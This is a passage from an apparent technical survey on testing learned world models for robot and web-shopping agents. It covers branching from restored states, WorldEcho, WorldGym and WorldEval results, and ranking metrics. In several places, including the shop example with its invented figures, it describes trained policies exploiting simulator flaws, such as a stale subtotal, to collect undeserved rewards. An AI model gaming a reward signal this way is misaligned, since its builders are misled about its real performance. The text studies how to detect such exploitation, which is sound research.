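The state's part cancels, leaving the effect of changing the action. This only requires both branches to start from the same state, so it also works for a shop, where 50 lamps can have quite different effects from 3 and no linear formula applies. The customer's name and the price of a lamp are the same on both real pages, so any difference comes from the action or from chance.

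In the linear case, $N$ logged steps provide, on average, $N\,w^{\top}\Sigma\,w$ of information about the action's effect in a direction $w$, where $\Sigma$ measures how much the logged policy varies its action within a single state. If the policy never varies the action in that direction, the information is zero for any $N$. The branching test supplies this variation directly, and because the tester picks the action, it also avoids the confounding in the forest game with the two bears.

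The builders still need to check each prediction as well as the differences between predictions. Suppose a customer has 80 dollars and wants as many lamps as possible. Two lamps cost 60 dollars and three cost 90, but a simulator that leaves 20 dollars off every total shows 40 and 70. The difference is right, and the agent still orders a lamp too many. If $e(a)$ is the simulator's error on action $a$, then

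$$\|e(a')\|\le\|e(a)\|+\|e(a)-e(a')\|,$$

so a simulator that is accurate on the logged action and on the difference must also be accurate on the alternative. *MA-WAM* checks the agent's choice itself. *MA-WAM* (2026), a simulator for teams of agents, restores each of 64 saved states per task, executes every candidate plan for several steps and adds up the real rewards. One of its scores is how often the plan that the simulator ranked highest was really the best.

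Comparing only what appears on the screen can miss an action's effect. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, cloned the full state of a small physics program in which forces push a soft object. From each cloned state, the program applied either the recorded force or a different one. In 41.5% of 3,000 pairs, the two images one step later were identical, although the object's particles had moved differently. In the shop, changing the default address may leave the cart page unchanged, so comparing pages would not catch a simulator that ignores the new address. The builders can also compare the database records, or add a step to each branch that shows the difference on the screen, such as opening the address book.

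Subramanian's learned simulator also responded weakly to the action even when the action's effect was visible. Among the 579 pairs with the clearest differences, changing the action moved its prediction by a median of 0.5% of the real change in one trained copy and 2.2% in another, measured by squared distance. The network was much more responsive to the state, since changing the state by a matching amount moved the prediction 190 times as much in the first copy and 53 times as much in the second.

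### Saving and restoring the real environment

Branching from a restored state is an old idea. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a widely used training method, tried several actions from each of several states to estimate how much better one action was than another. It used the same random numbers in every branch so that chance affected every branch in the same way. The paper acknowledges that branching takes many more simulator calls and works only where the system can be reset to any chosen state.

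Game emulators usually have commands for saving and loading their state. For Atari games, *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) saves the emulator's memory, its random-number state, the most recent frames, and the step counters in the surrounding software. Web servers are harder to save and restore because part of their state exists only in running processes. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) reports that Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, cannot clone a running container, and adds a way to copy the processes, memory, files and network state together. *Planarian* (2026) combines a checkpoint of the processes with a snapshot of the file system. *DeltaBox* (2026) keeps frozen copies of processes in memory and can start a new branch from one within milliseconds.

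A screenshot does not record everything needed to restore a state. *GUI-CC* (2026), a benchmark for simulators of graphical interfaces, lists navigation history, settings and user-created content among the things a screen may not show. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) gives the example of a paste command, whose result depends on what the user copied earlier. Even a copy of the shop's database might leave out the login session. The shop also cannot save the systems that payment and delivery companies run, so the test site needs stand-ins for them.

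Restoring the starting state needs the same check as the reset before a replay. Subramanian replayed all 2,000 recorded episodes and reproduced all 393 million stored image values. An earlier replay on Linux had not matched the recording exactly, so running all the branches on the same kind of machine is sensible.

### WorldEcho

Detailed results exist for robots, with a physics simulator standing in for the real environment. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, present WorldEcho, a test with 1,750 queries on 50 tasks in RoboTwin, a physics simulator for two-armed robots. Each query consists of camera images of a scene, an instruction and 32 actions. The learned simulator generates a video of what follows. RoboTwin executes the same actions from the same starting state and supplies the reference video, even if the task fails. The queries are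 of five kinds:

- **Demonstrated actions** are those an expert took in that scene.
- **Transferred actions** are an expert's actions from a different starting scene.
- **Small perturbations** are slightly altered expert actions.
- **Policy actions** come from a learned policy.
- **Feasible actions** are samples from the whole range of movements that the robot can make.

The scoring starts with a visual gate. A video passes if its image quality and smoothness of motion are high enough, the robot's grippers are visible, and a vision-language model finds no blurred, broken or vanishing arms. A separate model then estimates the position and rotation of both grippers in the generated and reference videos. An alignment method allows for small differences in timing, and the remaining mismatch is the path error $D$, which combines position and rotation on a scale of metres. The score for a query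 is

$$S=\begin{cases}D & \text{if the video passes the gate,}\\ 0.3 & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

Chen and colleagues average this gated error within each task and then across tasks. They tested six published simulators after training each on expert demonstrations. On the four kinds of off-expert query, the gated error was 0.022 to 0.048 m higher than on demonstrated actions, and visual failures were 3.45 to 7.15 percentage points more common. At a penalty of 0.3 per failure, the extra failures would account for roughly 0.010 to 0.021 m of the increase. The path error alone rose by 0.010 to 0.035 m, so there would be a gap even without the penalty.

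The ranking of simulators depends on whether the score penalizes visual failures. Among the expert-trained simulators, Cosmos-Predict2.5 had the lowest path error, 0.0190, but the third-lowest gated error, 0.0551. It failed the visual gate on 12.9% of the queries, and the penalties for those failures make up about 0.039 of its gated error. A team choosing a simulator should therefore look at path errors and visual failures separately.

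On 40 clips, the path error had a rank correlation of −0.83 with the median human rating, so clips with lower error usually got better ratings. The visual checks were more lenient than the raters. Each check was tested on only 15 clips, and it accepted at least 90% of the clips that people accepted but rejected only 50% to 80% of the clips that people rejected.

### How much wider data helped

Chen and colleagues then tried three remedies, combined in a simulator called WorldSync. The first is training data that covers all five kinds of action. The second is an auxiliary network that predicts the grippers' movements from the simulator's internal features, which pushes those features to represent the motion. They remove this network after training. The third trains the simulator on pairs of recordings that start from the same observation but contain different actions, so that it learns to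 match the difference between the two real outcomes.

The wider data helped all six of the other simulators. The table gives errors over all 1,750 queries.

| Simulator | Gated error, expert data | Gated error, wider data | Path error, wider data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CtrlWorld | 0.0379 | 0.0293 | 0.0210 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0.0551 | 0.0445 | 0.0127 |
| Cosmos3 | 0.0989 | 0.0799 | 0.0419 |
| DreamDojo | 0.0313 | 0.0237 | 0.0151 |
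| Motus | 0.0708 | 0.0371 | 0.0292 |
| LingBotVA | 0.0572 | 0.0446 | 0.0340 |
| WorldSync | – | 0.0234 | 0.0176 |

Broader training data cut the gated error by 19% to 48%. WorldSync, with its two additional objectives, had a gated error only 0.0003 lower than DreamDojo's, and its path error was higher. Adding about 1,000 hours of robot recordings lowered WorldSync's gated error slightly further, to 0.0228. DreamDojo had already trained on 44,711 hours of first-person human video, while WorldSync started from a general video model, so comparing the two models cannot isolate what the two objectives add.

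A second experiment kept the network the same and changed only the training:

| Training | Gated error | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert data | 0.0352 | 0.0314 |
| Wider data | 0.0264 | 0.0204 |
| Wider data and matched differences | 0.0214 | 0.0176 |
| Wider data and motion prediction | 0.0232 | 0.0172 |
| Wider data and both objectives | 0.0193 | 0.0138 |

Here wider data reduced the gated error by 0.0088, and the two objectives together reduced it by another 0.0071. The objectives evidently help this network, even though they gave WorldSync almost no lead over the best competitor.

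The experiment is small. Chen and colleagues say it covers ten tasks, but elsewhere they give the same figures for the first two rows as results on four tasks. The visual pass rates, 97.86% and 98.57%, equal 137 and 138 out of 140, which fits four tasks with 35 queries each. With 140 queries, a single visual failure changes the gated error by about 0.002, so the table is not enough to tell which of the two objectives is better.

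Chen and colleagues also added the kinds of off-expert data one at a time. The gated error fell from 0.0352 to 0.0336 with feasible actions, then to 0.0330 with perturbations, 0.0300 with transferred actions and 0.0264 with policy actions. The learned policy's actions brought the largest drop, but they were added last, and a different order might have changed the size of each drop.

Wu and colleagues similarly trained on branches, using pairs of actions taken from restored states. When trained on logs alone, their simulator predicted the effect of changing the action no better than a constant guess on three control tasks. Training it to match the measured differences between paired outcomes, along with an objective that keeps the previous state recoverable, raised planning success by up to 14%. In a test world where actions have different effects in different hidden zones, 1,024 pairs helped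 more than 1.2 million extra steps of logged data. A few branches can evidently help more than a lot of extra logging when the log rarely varies the action.

### Training policies in the improved simulator

Chen and colleagues trained a policy with CtrlWorld, using expert data, on a task of rotating a QR code. The policy's success rate fell from 59% to 46% after one round of training and to 14% after two. In another task, emptying a small bin into a larger one, the simulator showed the robot lifting and pouring, but the same actions in RoboTwin left the container and its contents where they were.

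They therefore added two filters, which kept a simulated episode only if it showed progress on the task and its motion matched the actions. They then compared WorldSync with the expert-trained CtrlWorld under the same budgets. Bin emptying and cup stacking had two rounds of training, and the other tasks had one.

| Task | Before | With CtrlWorld | With WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptying a bin (RoboTwin) | 52% | 57% | 65% |
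| Stacking cups (real robot) | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing a box (real robot) | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Moving bread (real robot) | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Collecting pens (real robot) | 72% | 64% | 88% |

Each real-robot figure comes from 25 trials, so one trial changes it by four percentage points. Across the four real tasks, WorldSync's policies succeeded in 78 of 100 trials and CtrlWorld's in 61, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The eight-point gap on the bin task, from 100 trials each, could more easily be due to chance. CtrlWorld started with only expert data, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the wider data from the effects of the two objectives or of differences between the two networks.

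### When the measuring tool fails off-expert

The tool used to read an outcome can also get worse when the actions are unfamiliar. *WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 750 generated videos, 250 each for an expert's actions, a barely trained policy's actions, and actions taken from a different task. Three people rated how well each video followed its actions.

One automatic measure uses inverse dynamics, in which a network infers the robot's actions from the video. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.76 on expert actions but 0.28 on the other two kinds. For a measure that compares how the robot's pixels move, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.75. A vision-language model classified 91.7% of the off-expert videos as following their actions, while the human raters judged that 42.2% did.

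Co and colleagues also ran the inverse-dynamics tool on the reference videos, in which the motion is correct by construction. Its error was 3.1 times as high on the early policy's actions as on the expert's, and 5.6 times as high on actions from another task. Even a perfect simulator would therefore seem much worse on non-expert actions when measured with this tool.

WorldEcho also reads the robot's position from video, but with a different tool. Across all its reference videos, that tool's average error was 3.3 mm and 1.4 degrees, which is small compared with the 10 to 35 mm increases in path error. The tool is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though its error could be larger on some kinds of query.

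The 750 videos were a check on a larger test of more than 18,000 cases in three physics simulators. In one part, the robot repeated a successful movement with its gripper held open, so it could not pick anything up. Six learned simulators averaged only 38.6 out of 100 on keeping the object still. In a block-stacking task, the physics simulator showed lasting failure once the change to the actions reached 0.05, but two learned simulators did so only at 0.374 and 1.78. An agent trained in either learned simulator would get credit for clumsy movements. Several of the same researchers worked on WorldEcho, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

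A software team has its own measuring tool, perhaps a program that extracts the cart from a page or a language model that compares two pages. The team can test the tool by executing every branch twice in the real environment and scoring one real result against the other. If the two runs really match, the tool should report a match for every kind of action. If it misses a match for some kind of action, the team needs a better tool before the simulator's scores on those actions mean much.

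### The branching test for the shopping site

All five kinds of query also work for the shop. Its builders save 100 cart and product pages on a copy of the site, half from the earlier agent's sessions and half from the new agent's. The earlier agent is a model, so they can run it on any page to get the demonstrated action. They execute one action of each kind on every page. The figures below are invented for illustration.

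| Kind of action | Example | Page and stored cart both right | Wrong, but the page reports success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | The earlier agent presses "Checkout" | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Transferred | Apply a discount code from another customer's cart | 81 of 100 | 11 |
| Small perturbation | Type 3 instead of 2, or 50 instead of 5 | 55 of 100 | 33 |
| Policy | Whatever the new agent does on this page | 70 of 100 | 24 |
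| Feasible | Use a random button, link or box on the page | 88 of 100 | 3 |

The new agent's row gives the closest estimate of the error rate in training now, though half the pages come from the earlier agent's sessions. The perturbation row shows how poorly the simulator would do if training moved the agent towards quantity edits. The random actions look easy because most controls on a page are links. The five rows average 78%, but, as in EnvSimBench, the average depends on the mix of cases. With 100 pages, the margin of error on the new agent's 70% is about nine points.

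The last column counts the false successes, which would earn the agent undeserved rewards in training.

Five branches per page also give ten pairs of actions to compare. If the simulator predicts the same page for two actions whose real results differ, its prediction does not reflect the difference between them. Nam and colleagues' sensitivity test detects this too, but comparison with the real results can also show when the simulator's predictions change with the action but in the wrong way.

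Before running its queries, WorldEcho removed actions that the robot could not carry out. The shop should keep invalid actions in the test, such as applying an expired code or typing letters into the quantity box, because an agent early in training will try them.

### Short branches, stand-in environments and the choice of queries

A WorldEcho branch is 32 actions long, while the simulated episodes that trained the policies in Chen and colleagues' comparison were 224 actions long. A simulator could do well on every branch and still drift over an episode seven times as long. The shop's branches are one step long, so they would miss an error that first appears two pages later. The builders can let the agent continue from each branch for a few more steps, but each extra step makes it harder to trace an error to the first action. Whole-episode replay is a better test of drift.

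RoboTwin is itself a simulator, written by programmers, that approximates contact and friction. WorldEcho therefore measures agreement with RoboTwin, and a learned simulator trained on RoboTwin's recordings can copy its mistakes and still score well. The results on real robots suggest that this agreement is useful, but they measure the policies' success, not the accuracy of each branch. Branching on a real robot requires putting every object back by hand, and *Kairos* (2026), which describes a simulator for robots, leaves this kind of test to future work. A copy of the shop's site is much closer to the original than RoboTwin is to the physical world, but it doesn't include other customers, who might buy the last lamp.

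The results also depend on which states and actions the builders choose. If every saved page comes from the earlier agent's sessions, the test never starts from the unusual carts that the new agent creates. Random actions rarely trigger rules that depend on several conditions at once, such as a discount code that fails only for a new customer with a sale item in the cart. A programmer who knows the site's code can add such cases by hand.

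## Comparing whole policies and searching for the worst one

A builder who wants a simulator only to choose between agents can accept more errors, provided that the agents come out in the right order. Suppose the shop has several versions of its agent and wants to release the best one without testing them all on the real site. To find out whether the simulator can make that choice, the builders run a set of policies in both places:

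1. Choose several policies and a set of starting states.
2. Run every policy in the real environment, and write $R_i$ for the success rate of policy $i$.
3. Run every policy in the simulator from the same starting states, letting it react to the simulated responses, and write $S_i$ for its success rate there.
4. Compare the two lists.

### Correlation and rank violation

The most common summary is the Pearson correlation,

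$$r=\frac{\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2\,\sum_i(S_i-\bar S)^2}},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the averages. It is 1 when the points $(R_i,S_i)$ lie on a rising straight line, so a simulator that scores every policy 20 points too high can still have a perfect correlation.

Robotics researchers often add the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, from SIMPLER, a 2024 study of testing robot policies in hand-built simulators. For $N$ policies,

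$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\;|R_i-R_j|\;\mathbf 1\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

For each policy, the formula takes the largest gap in real performance between that policy and any other it is ranked against in the wrong order. It then averages these gaps over all policies.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.75 |
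| D | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Here $r=0.0425/\sqrt{0.05\times0.0569}\approx0.80$. The simulator misorders only C and D, whose real success differs by 0.10, so the MMRV is $(0+0+0.10+0.10)/4=0.05$. Despite these good values, a team that released the policy with the highest simulated score would release C instead of D and lose 0.10 in real success.

The team should report that loss separately. If the simulator had swapped A and B instead, the MMRV would also be 0.05, but the loss would be zero. With 20 policies and one such swap at the top, the MMRV would fall to 0.01 while the loss stayed at 0.10.

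Four policies are also a very small sample. If simulated scores were unrelated to real ones and both followed normal distributions, the correlation across four policies would be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so one useless simulator in ten would reach 0.80 by chance.

### WorldGym and WorldEval

Most published tests of this kind concern robots, because real trials are slow. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes an early version of the system that later papers call WorldGym. It is a single video model, trained on recordings from nine kinds of robot and from LIBERO, a physics simulator. The model generates video from the policy's actions, and GPT-4o judges from some of the frames whether the robot completed the task.

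LIBERO served as the real environment. The researchers ran OpenVLA, an openly available robot policy that supplied some of WorldGym's training data, on four groups of tasks, with 32 attempts for each. They made three weaker policies by adding random noise to OpenVLA's actions. The first row below averages OpenVLA's results over the four groups.

| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the learned simulator |
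|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| With noise 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With noise 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With noise 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the simulator preserves the ranking of policies. This holds when the three noisy policies are compared with one another. For OpenVLA itself, they show that the simulator ordered the four groups of tasks correctly by difficulty, which is not evidence that it can choose between policies. When all four policies are ranked together, the simulator puts the slightly noisy one first, although its real success rate is less than a seventh of the original's. The correlation is 0.47 and the MMRV is 0.29. The simulated scores have standard errors of up to 0.16, so the order of these two policies, at 0.50 and 0.42, is uncertain, but the simulator clearly failed to reproduce the real gap of 0.58 between them.

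The researchers suggest that the video model tends to predict success wrongly when the actions are unfamiliar. The learned simulator that Liu, Xiong and colleagues built for language agents had the same problem with an agent that acted at random.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *WorldEval*, compared four robot policies on five tasks, with 40 attempts at each and more than 1,000 real trials in total. They fine-tuned a video model on 1,400 real robot recordings and used Gemini 2.0 to judge the generated videos. On the three tasks that also had a hand-built simulator of the same robot, the learned simulator's correlation with real success averaged 0.94 and its MMRV 0.044, compared with 0.41 and 0.26 for the hand-built simulator. This is a strong result for so few policies, since WorldEval ranked all four correctly on two of the three tasks, and a random ordering has only a 1 in 24 chance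 of doing so on any one task.

The agreement depended heavily on how actions were represented. WorldEval receives the policy network's internal representation of its next action rather than the robot's motor commands. When the researchers replaced this representation with two other action encodings, the correlation fell from 0.94 to −0.33 with one and −0.86 with the other, so the simulator tended to rank good policies below bad ones.

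The internal representation may also reveal which policy is acting. A simulator could then learn that one policy usually succeeds and another usually fails, and generate videos accordingly, without predicting the effects of their actions. The published tests do not rule this out. Researchers could check by giving the simulator a strong policy's representation from a moment when that policy was making a known mistake, and seeing whether the video shows the mistake.

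### Newer tests

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained a small simulator for each task on about 600 recorded episodes, which took one person around six hours to collect. They tested four types of policy, at intermediate and final stages of training, from 20 starting arrangements on each of four real tasks. The correlations between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, and the simulated scores were slightly too high on three tasks. The starting arrangements came from the simulator's training distribution, so the test was easier than one with new arrangements.

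Real tests with 20 attempts per policy are also noisy. If one policy really succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%, such a test will rank them in the wrong order roughly one time in four, so even a perfect simulator's ranking would often differ from the test's.

The largest study, *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared seven video models as evaluators on eight kinds of manipulation task. It used 324,000 simulated segments, or roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete episodes at about 20 to 30 segments each. People scored each episode from 0 to 3, giving at least 2 if the outcome was right and at most 1 if it was wrong, however good or bad the video looked. The best evaluators were the models that kept following the robot's actions over a long episode, and realistic-looking frames mattered less. The paper's own simulator improved the main measure of agreement by 14.9% over strong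 alternatives.

A high correlation between simulated and real success doesn't always mean that a simulator can rank policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) runs three policies on 17 WorldGym tasks inside five simulators. It correlates simulated with real success over the 17 tasks of each policy, or over all 51 combinations of policy and task. A simulator that gave all three policies the same score on each task, high on easy tasks and low on hard ones, could do well on both correlations and still be useless for choosing a policy. That choice requires comparing the policies' averages over all the tasks, or comparing the policies separately within each task.

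### Whether the tested policies resemble the trained ones

A correlation also depends on how different the tested policies are. If the simulator's errors are independent of the policies' real success rates, the expected correlation is approximately

$$r\approx\frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2}},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the real success rates and $\sigma_E$ that of the simulator's errors. With $\sigma_E=0.10$, a set that runs from barely trained to finished policies might have $\sigma_R=0.25$ and a correlation of 0.93. Ten similar candidates for release might have $\sigma_R=0.03$, and the same simulator would have a correlation of 0.29. Including weak policies is an easy way to get a high correlation, and it tests a choice that nobody needs help with.

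Policies trained inside the simulator are harder to compare, because training affects the errors in their simulated scores. Suppose the shop adds a fifth policy, E, after a long run of reinforcement learning in the simulator. E has learned to exploit the stale subtotal, and it scores 0.95 in the simulator but 0.35 on the real site. Although the simulator has not changed, adding E lowers the correlation from 0.80 to 0.14 and raises the MMRV to 0.14. Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score now gives a real score 0.25 below the best available.

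The policies in the WorldGym, WorldEval and Interactive World Simulator tests were learned from recordings or, in WorldGym's case, deliberately made worse. None had been optimised against the simulator. A survey of video models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), also warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. The tests therefore support using a simulator to compare policies of the kinds tested, but not to judge a policy produced by a million steps of optimisation against it.

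Some newer protocols optimise a policy in the learned simulator before testing it elsewhere. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) keeps each learned simulator fixed, trains a policy in it by reinforcement learning, and scores the policy in a physics simulator. *World-Gymnast* (2026) also trains a policy in a learned simulator, and tests it in WorldGym and on real robot arms. The shop can do something similar by saving copies of its agent at intervals during training and adding them to the ranking test. The first copy that ranks much higher in the simulator than on the real site shows when exploitation began.

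### The largest value gap over all policies

Any ranking test covers a finite list of policies, and the policy that does the damage may not be on it. Dann and colleagues therefore propose choosing the simulator by its worst error in value over a whole class $\Pi$ of policies:

$$\min_{\hat P}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\left|V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}\right|.$$

This is a two-player game. One player picks a policy to maximize the gap between real and simulated value, and the other picks a simulator to minimize that maximum gap.

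The largest gap matters because it limits what a builder can lose. Suppose no policy's gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest simulated value and $\pi^*$ the one that is really best. Then

$$V^{\hat\pi}\;\ge\;\hat V^{\hat\pi}-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat V^{\pi^*}-\varepsilon\;\ge\;V^{\pi^*}-2\varepsilon.$$

Choosing in the simulator costs at most $2\varepsilon$, however long the search through $\Pi$ was. No correlation gives a guarantee like this.

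Dann and colleagues place their criterion on a ladder of four, from the most demanding to the least:

1. **Trajectory matching.** Under every policy, whole sessions in the simulator have nearly the same probabilities as real sessions.
2. **One-step matching.** The next state has nearly the right probabilities wherever the relevant policies go.
3. **Policy-value matching.** Every policy in the class earns nearly the same reward in both places.
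4. **Optimal-value matching.** The best policy in the simulator earns nearly as much there as the best real policy earns in reality.

A simulator that meets the first criterion gives correct results for every reward function, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but no simulator of a large system can meet it. The fourth is much too weak. Suppose that on the real site an agent that presses "Add to cart" succeeds 80% of the time and one that types quantities succeeds 30% of the time, and that the simulator swaps these figures. The best value is 0.80 in both, so the simulator meets the criterion exactly, but a builder who trusts it releases the agent that types quantities, which succeeds only 30% of the time on the real site.

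Dann and colleagues choose the third as their objective. The choice matters most when the simulator can't represent everything, because this criterion lets it leave out details that affect no policy's reward. The drawback is that the simulator can be relied on only for the reward it was built with. If the shop later starts rewarding its agent for using a customer's gift card, a simulator that ignored gift cards may fail.

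### Replacing the worst policy with a critic

Finding the worst policy for every candidate simulator would take far too long. The simulation lemma offers a shortcut, because it bounds every policy's gap in terms of one-step errors. Dann and colleagues replace the policy player with a critic, a function $D(s,a,s')$ with values between −1 and 1 that tries to tell real next states from simulated ones. For each state and action, the largest difference it can find is

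$$\max_D\;\Big(\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\big[D(s,a,s')\big]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}\big[D(s,a,s')\big]\Big)=2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P).$$

Training alternates between improving the critic and changing the simulator to shrink the difference the critic measures. Generative adversarial networks, which are used to generate images, learn in much the same way.

In the two-action example, the critic can give 1 to correct cart pages and −1 to wrong ones. The difference between its average scores on real and simulated pages is then 1.2 for quantity edits, which the simulator gets wrong 60% of the time, and 0.02 for "Add to cart". Averaged over the log, the difference is $0.99\times0.02+0.01\times1.2=0.0318$, twice the logged error of 0.0159. The difference is much larger for quantity edits, but they have a weight of only 1% in the average.

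To recover a guarantee for every policy, the bound multiplies the critic's average by a coverage constant, the concentrability coefficient for the worst policy in the class. Here that policy types a quantity at every step, and the constant is 100. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that the critic removes the strategic part of the game, because it looks for errors in the data rather than errors a policy would seek out. This problem has to be fixed through the choice of data.

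### An agent rewarded for errors

Their main theoretical result shows how to choose it. Take the real environment, with its real transitions, and replace the reward with the simulator's one-step error,

$$r_{\text{err}}(s,a)=W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

$W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation, it counts a near miss as a small error. Dann and colleagues call this modified environment the Error-MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement-learning problem, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for the policy that collects the most error.

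If every wrong page counts as a distance of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the shop's earlier agent collects a total of 0.159 in the Error-MDP and the new agent collects 3.05. The policy with the highest total, 6, types a quantity at every step. It would have been harder to identify quantity edits as the problem from any log of the earlier agent.

The theorem links this total to the original objective:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\left|V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}\right|\;\le\;\gamma L_v\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V^{\pi}_{\text{err}},$$

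where $V^{\pi}_{\text{err}}$ is the total error that a policy collects and $L_v$ limits how quickly simulated value can change between neighbouring states. Dann and colleagues describe the two problems as formally equivalent, but the theorem proves only an upper bound, and the bound can be very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, the right-hand side in the shop example is $0.9\times10\times6=54$, although no value can exceed 10.

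The exact equation behind the simulation lemma also expresses the gap as a sum of one-step errors, but it measures each error by its effect on the policy's own simulated value. A reward defined this way changes whenever the policy changes, so maximizing it is not an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Using a plain distance between next states makes the reward independent of the policy, but it also counts errors that have no effect on value, so the result is not an equality. In the room with the television showing static, for example, an agent rewarded for errors could keep collecting reward by sitting in front of the screen.

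### Which errors cost reward

An error can be weighted by its effect on value, which is the difference in value between the real next state and the predicted one. Suppose a customer has 80 dollars and the agent enters a quantity of 3 for a 30-dollar lamp. The simulated cart shows 60 dollars and has a 90% chance of ending in a successful order, while the real cart shows 90 dollars and has a 10% chance, so the error has a weight of 0.8. A banner in the wrong colour usually has a weight of zero. Dann and colleagues recommend a training loss that combines these weights with how often the relevant policies visit each state.

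Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, measure the effect directly for a single failed session. They rerun the session many times, varying which steps follow the simulator's rules and which follow the real environment's, and record the final return each time. A step's share of the blame is its average effect on the return over these combinations, called its Shapley value.

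One test used the ordinary video game Pong as the simulator and a version whose screen sometimes went black as reality. A policy scored 21 in the simulator and 15 in reality. The screen was black at 15 steps, but only two of them caused the drop in score, which appeared more than 50 steps later. Counting prediction errors would have given all 15 black steps equal weight.

Trying every combination of 1,750 steps is impossible, so the method first assigns blame to large blocks of steps, drops the blocks with almost none, then halves the remaining blocks and repeats. It found the two steps after 11 rounds. The method assumes that few steps matter and that their effects don't cancel. The researchers planted the errors in ordinary game simulators, so the test shows that the method can find known errors. It is still unknown how well the method works on the many small errors of a learned simulator.

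A ten-step shop session with three wrong pages has only eight combinations of those pages, so the builders can try them all if they can restore the site's state.

### How well the adversarial search worked

Dann and colleagues' algorithm trains a critic, refits the simulator, and collects new real transitions where the critic finds large errors. The first of their three tests used a small two-dimensional world with a wall, a narrow gap and a strong wind near the gap. Data from a random policy seldom covered the gap. The critic found large errors there, and the final simulator had learned the wind's effect.

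The second test used five simulated control tasks with 3 to 23 state dimensions. The initial data under-represented sensitive regions, such as when a foot hits the ground. The table shows the prediction error of the adversarial simulator and of an ordinary one fitted only to this data.

| Task | Ordinary, all regions | Adversarial, all regions | Ordinary, sensitive regions | Adversarial, sensitive regions |
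|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

In the sensitive regions, the error was between 1.5 and 2.2 times lower. The pendulum simulator got worse on average, but the objective is meant to trade average accuracy for accuracy in those regions. Unlike the ordinary simulator, the adversarial one also received new data from the regions where it was weak, which may explain part of the gain, perhaps most of it. A third simulator, trained on the same number of new transitions chosen at random, would have separated the two effects.

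The third test is fairer, because both methods collected a million real steps. The baseline collected its steps with a reward-seeking agent. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside each simulator, without any penalty for straying from the data, and ran it in the real task. Over five runs, policies from the adversarial simulator came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while policies from the baseline simulator failed on three. A reward-seeking agent soon stops visiting places where it does badly, so its simulator never learns what happens there.

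These experiments were small. The networks had three layers of 256 units, and the four tasks in the last test were balancing a pole, swinging it up, swinging up a pendulum and moving a two-jointed arm to a target. The method also needed careful settings. On Hopper, the error in sensitive regions was 0.077 with the weight of any new sample limited to 3, and 0.119 with a limit of 10. The experiments show that the idea works where real steps are easy to collect, but they don't show whether a critic can learn a useful distance between two web pages.

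### The cost of a search and what a failed one proves

A million steps in a physics program take little time. If each step on the shop's site takes five seconds, a million take 58 days, or about 14 hours on 100 parallel copies. Robots are far slower. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenVLA in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human work. The search also has to run on a copy of the site, because an agent looking for the simulator's worst mistakes will try strange orders, deletions and refunds.

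A search can use fewer real sessions if it starts from policies that score well in the simulator. The builders can train ten agents in the simulator, with different random seeds and slightly different rewards, and run each for 200 sessions on the copy, for a total of 2,000 real sessions. This finds policies whose performance the simulator overestimates, which are the ones that training would produce, but it will miss good policies whose performance the simulator underestimates.

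If the search finds an agent that scores 0.95 in the simulator and 0.35 on the real site over a few hundred sessions, the simulator is exploitable, however accurate it is on held-out data. The builders still have to decide whether training could plausibly produce such an agent. For example, a policy that types 7,319 into every quantity box may reveal a real error that no customer's order will ever trigger.

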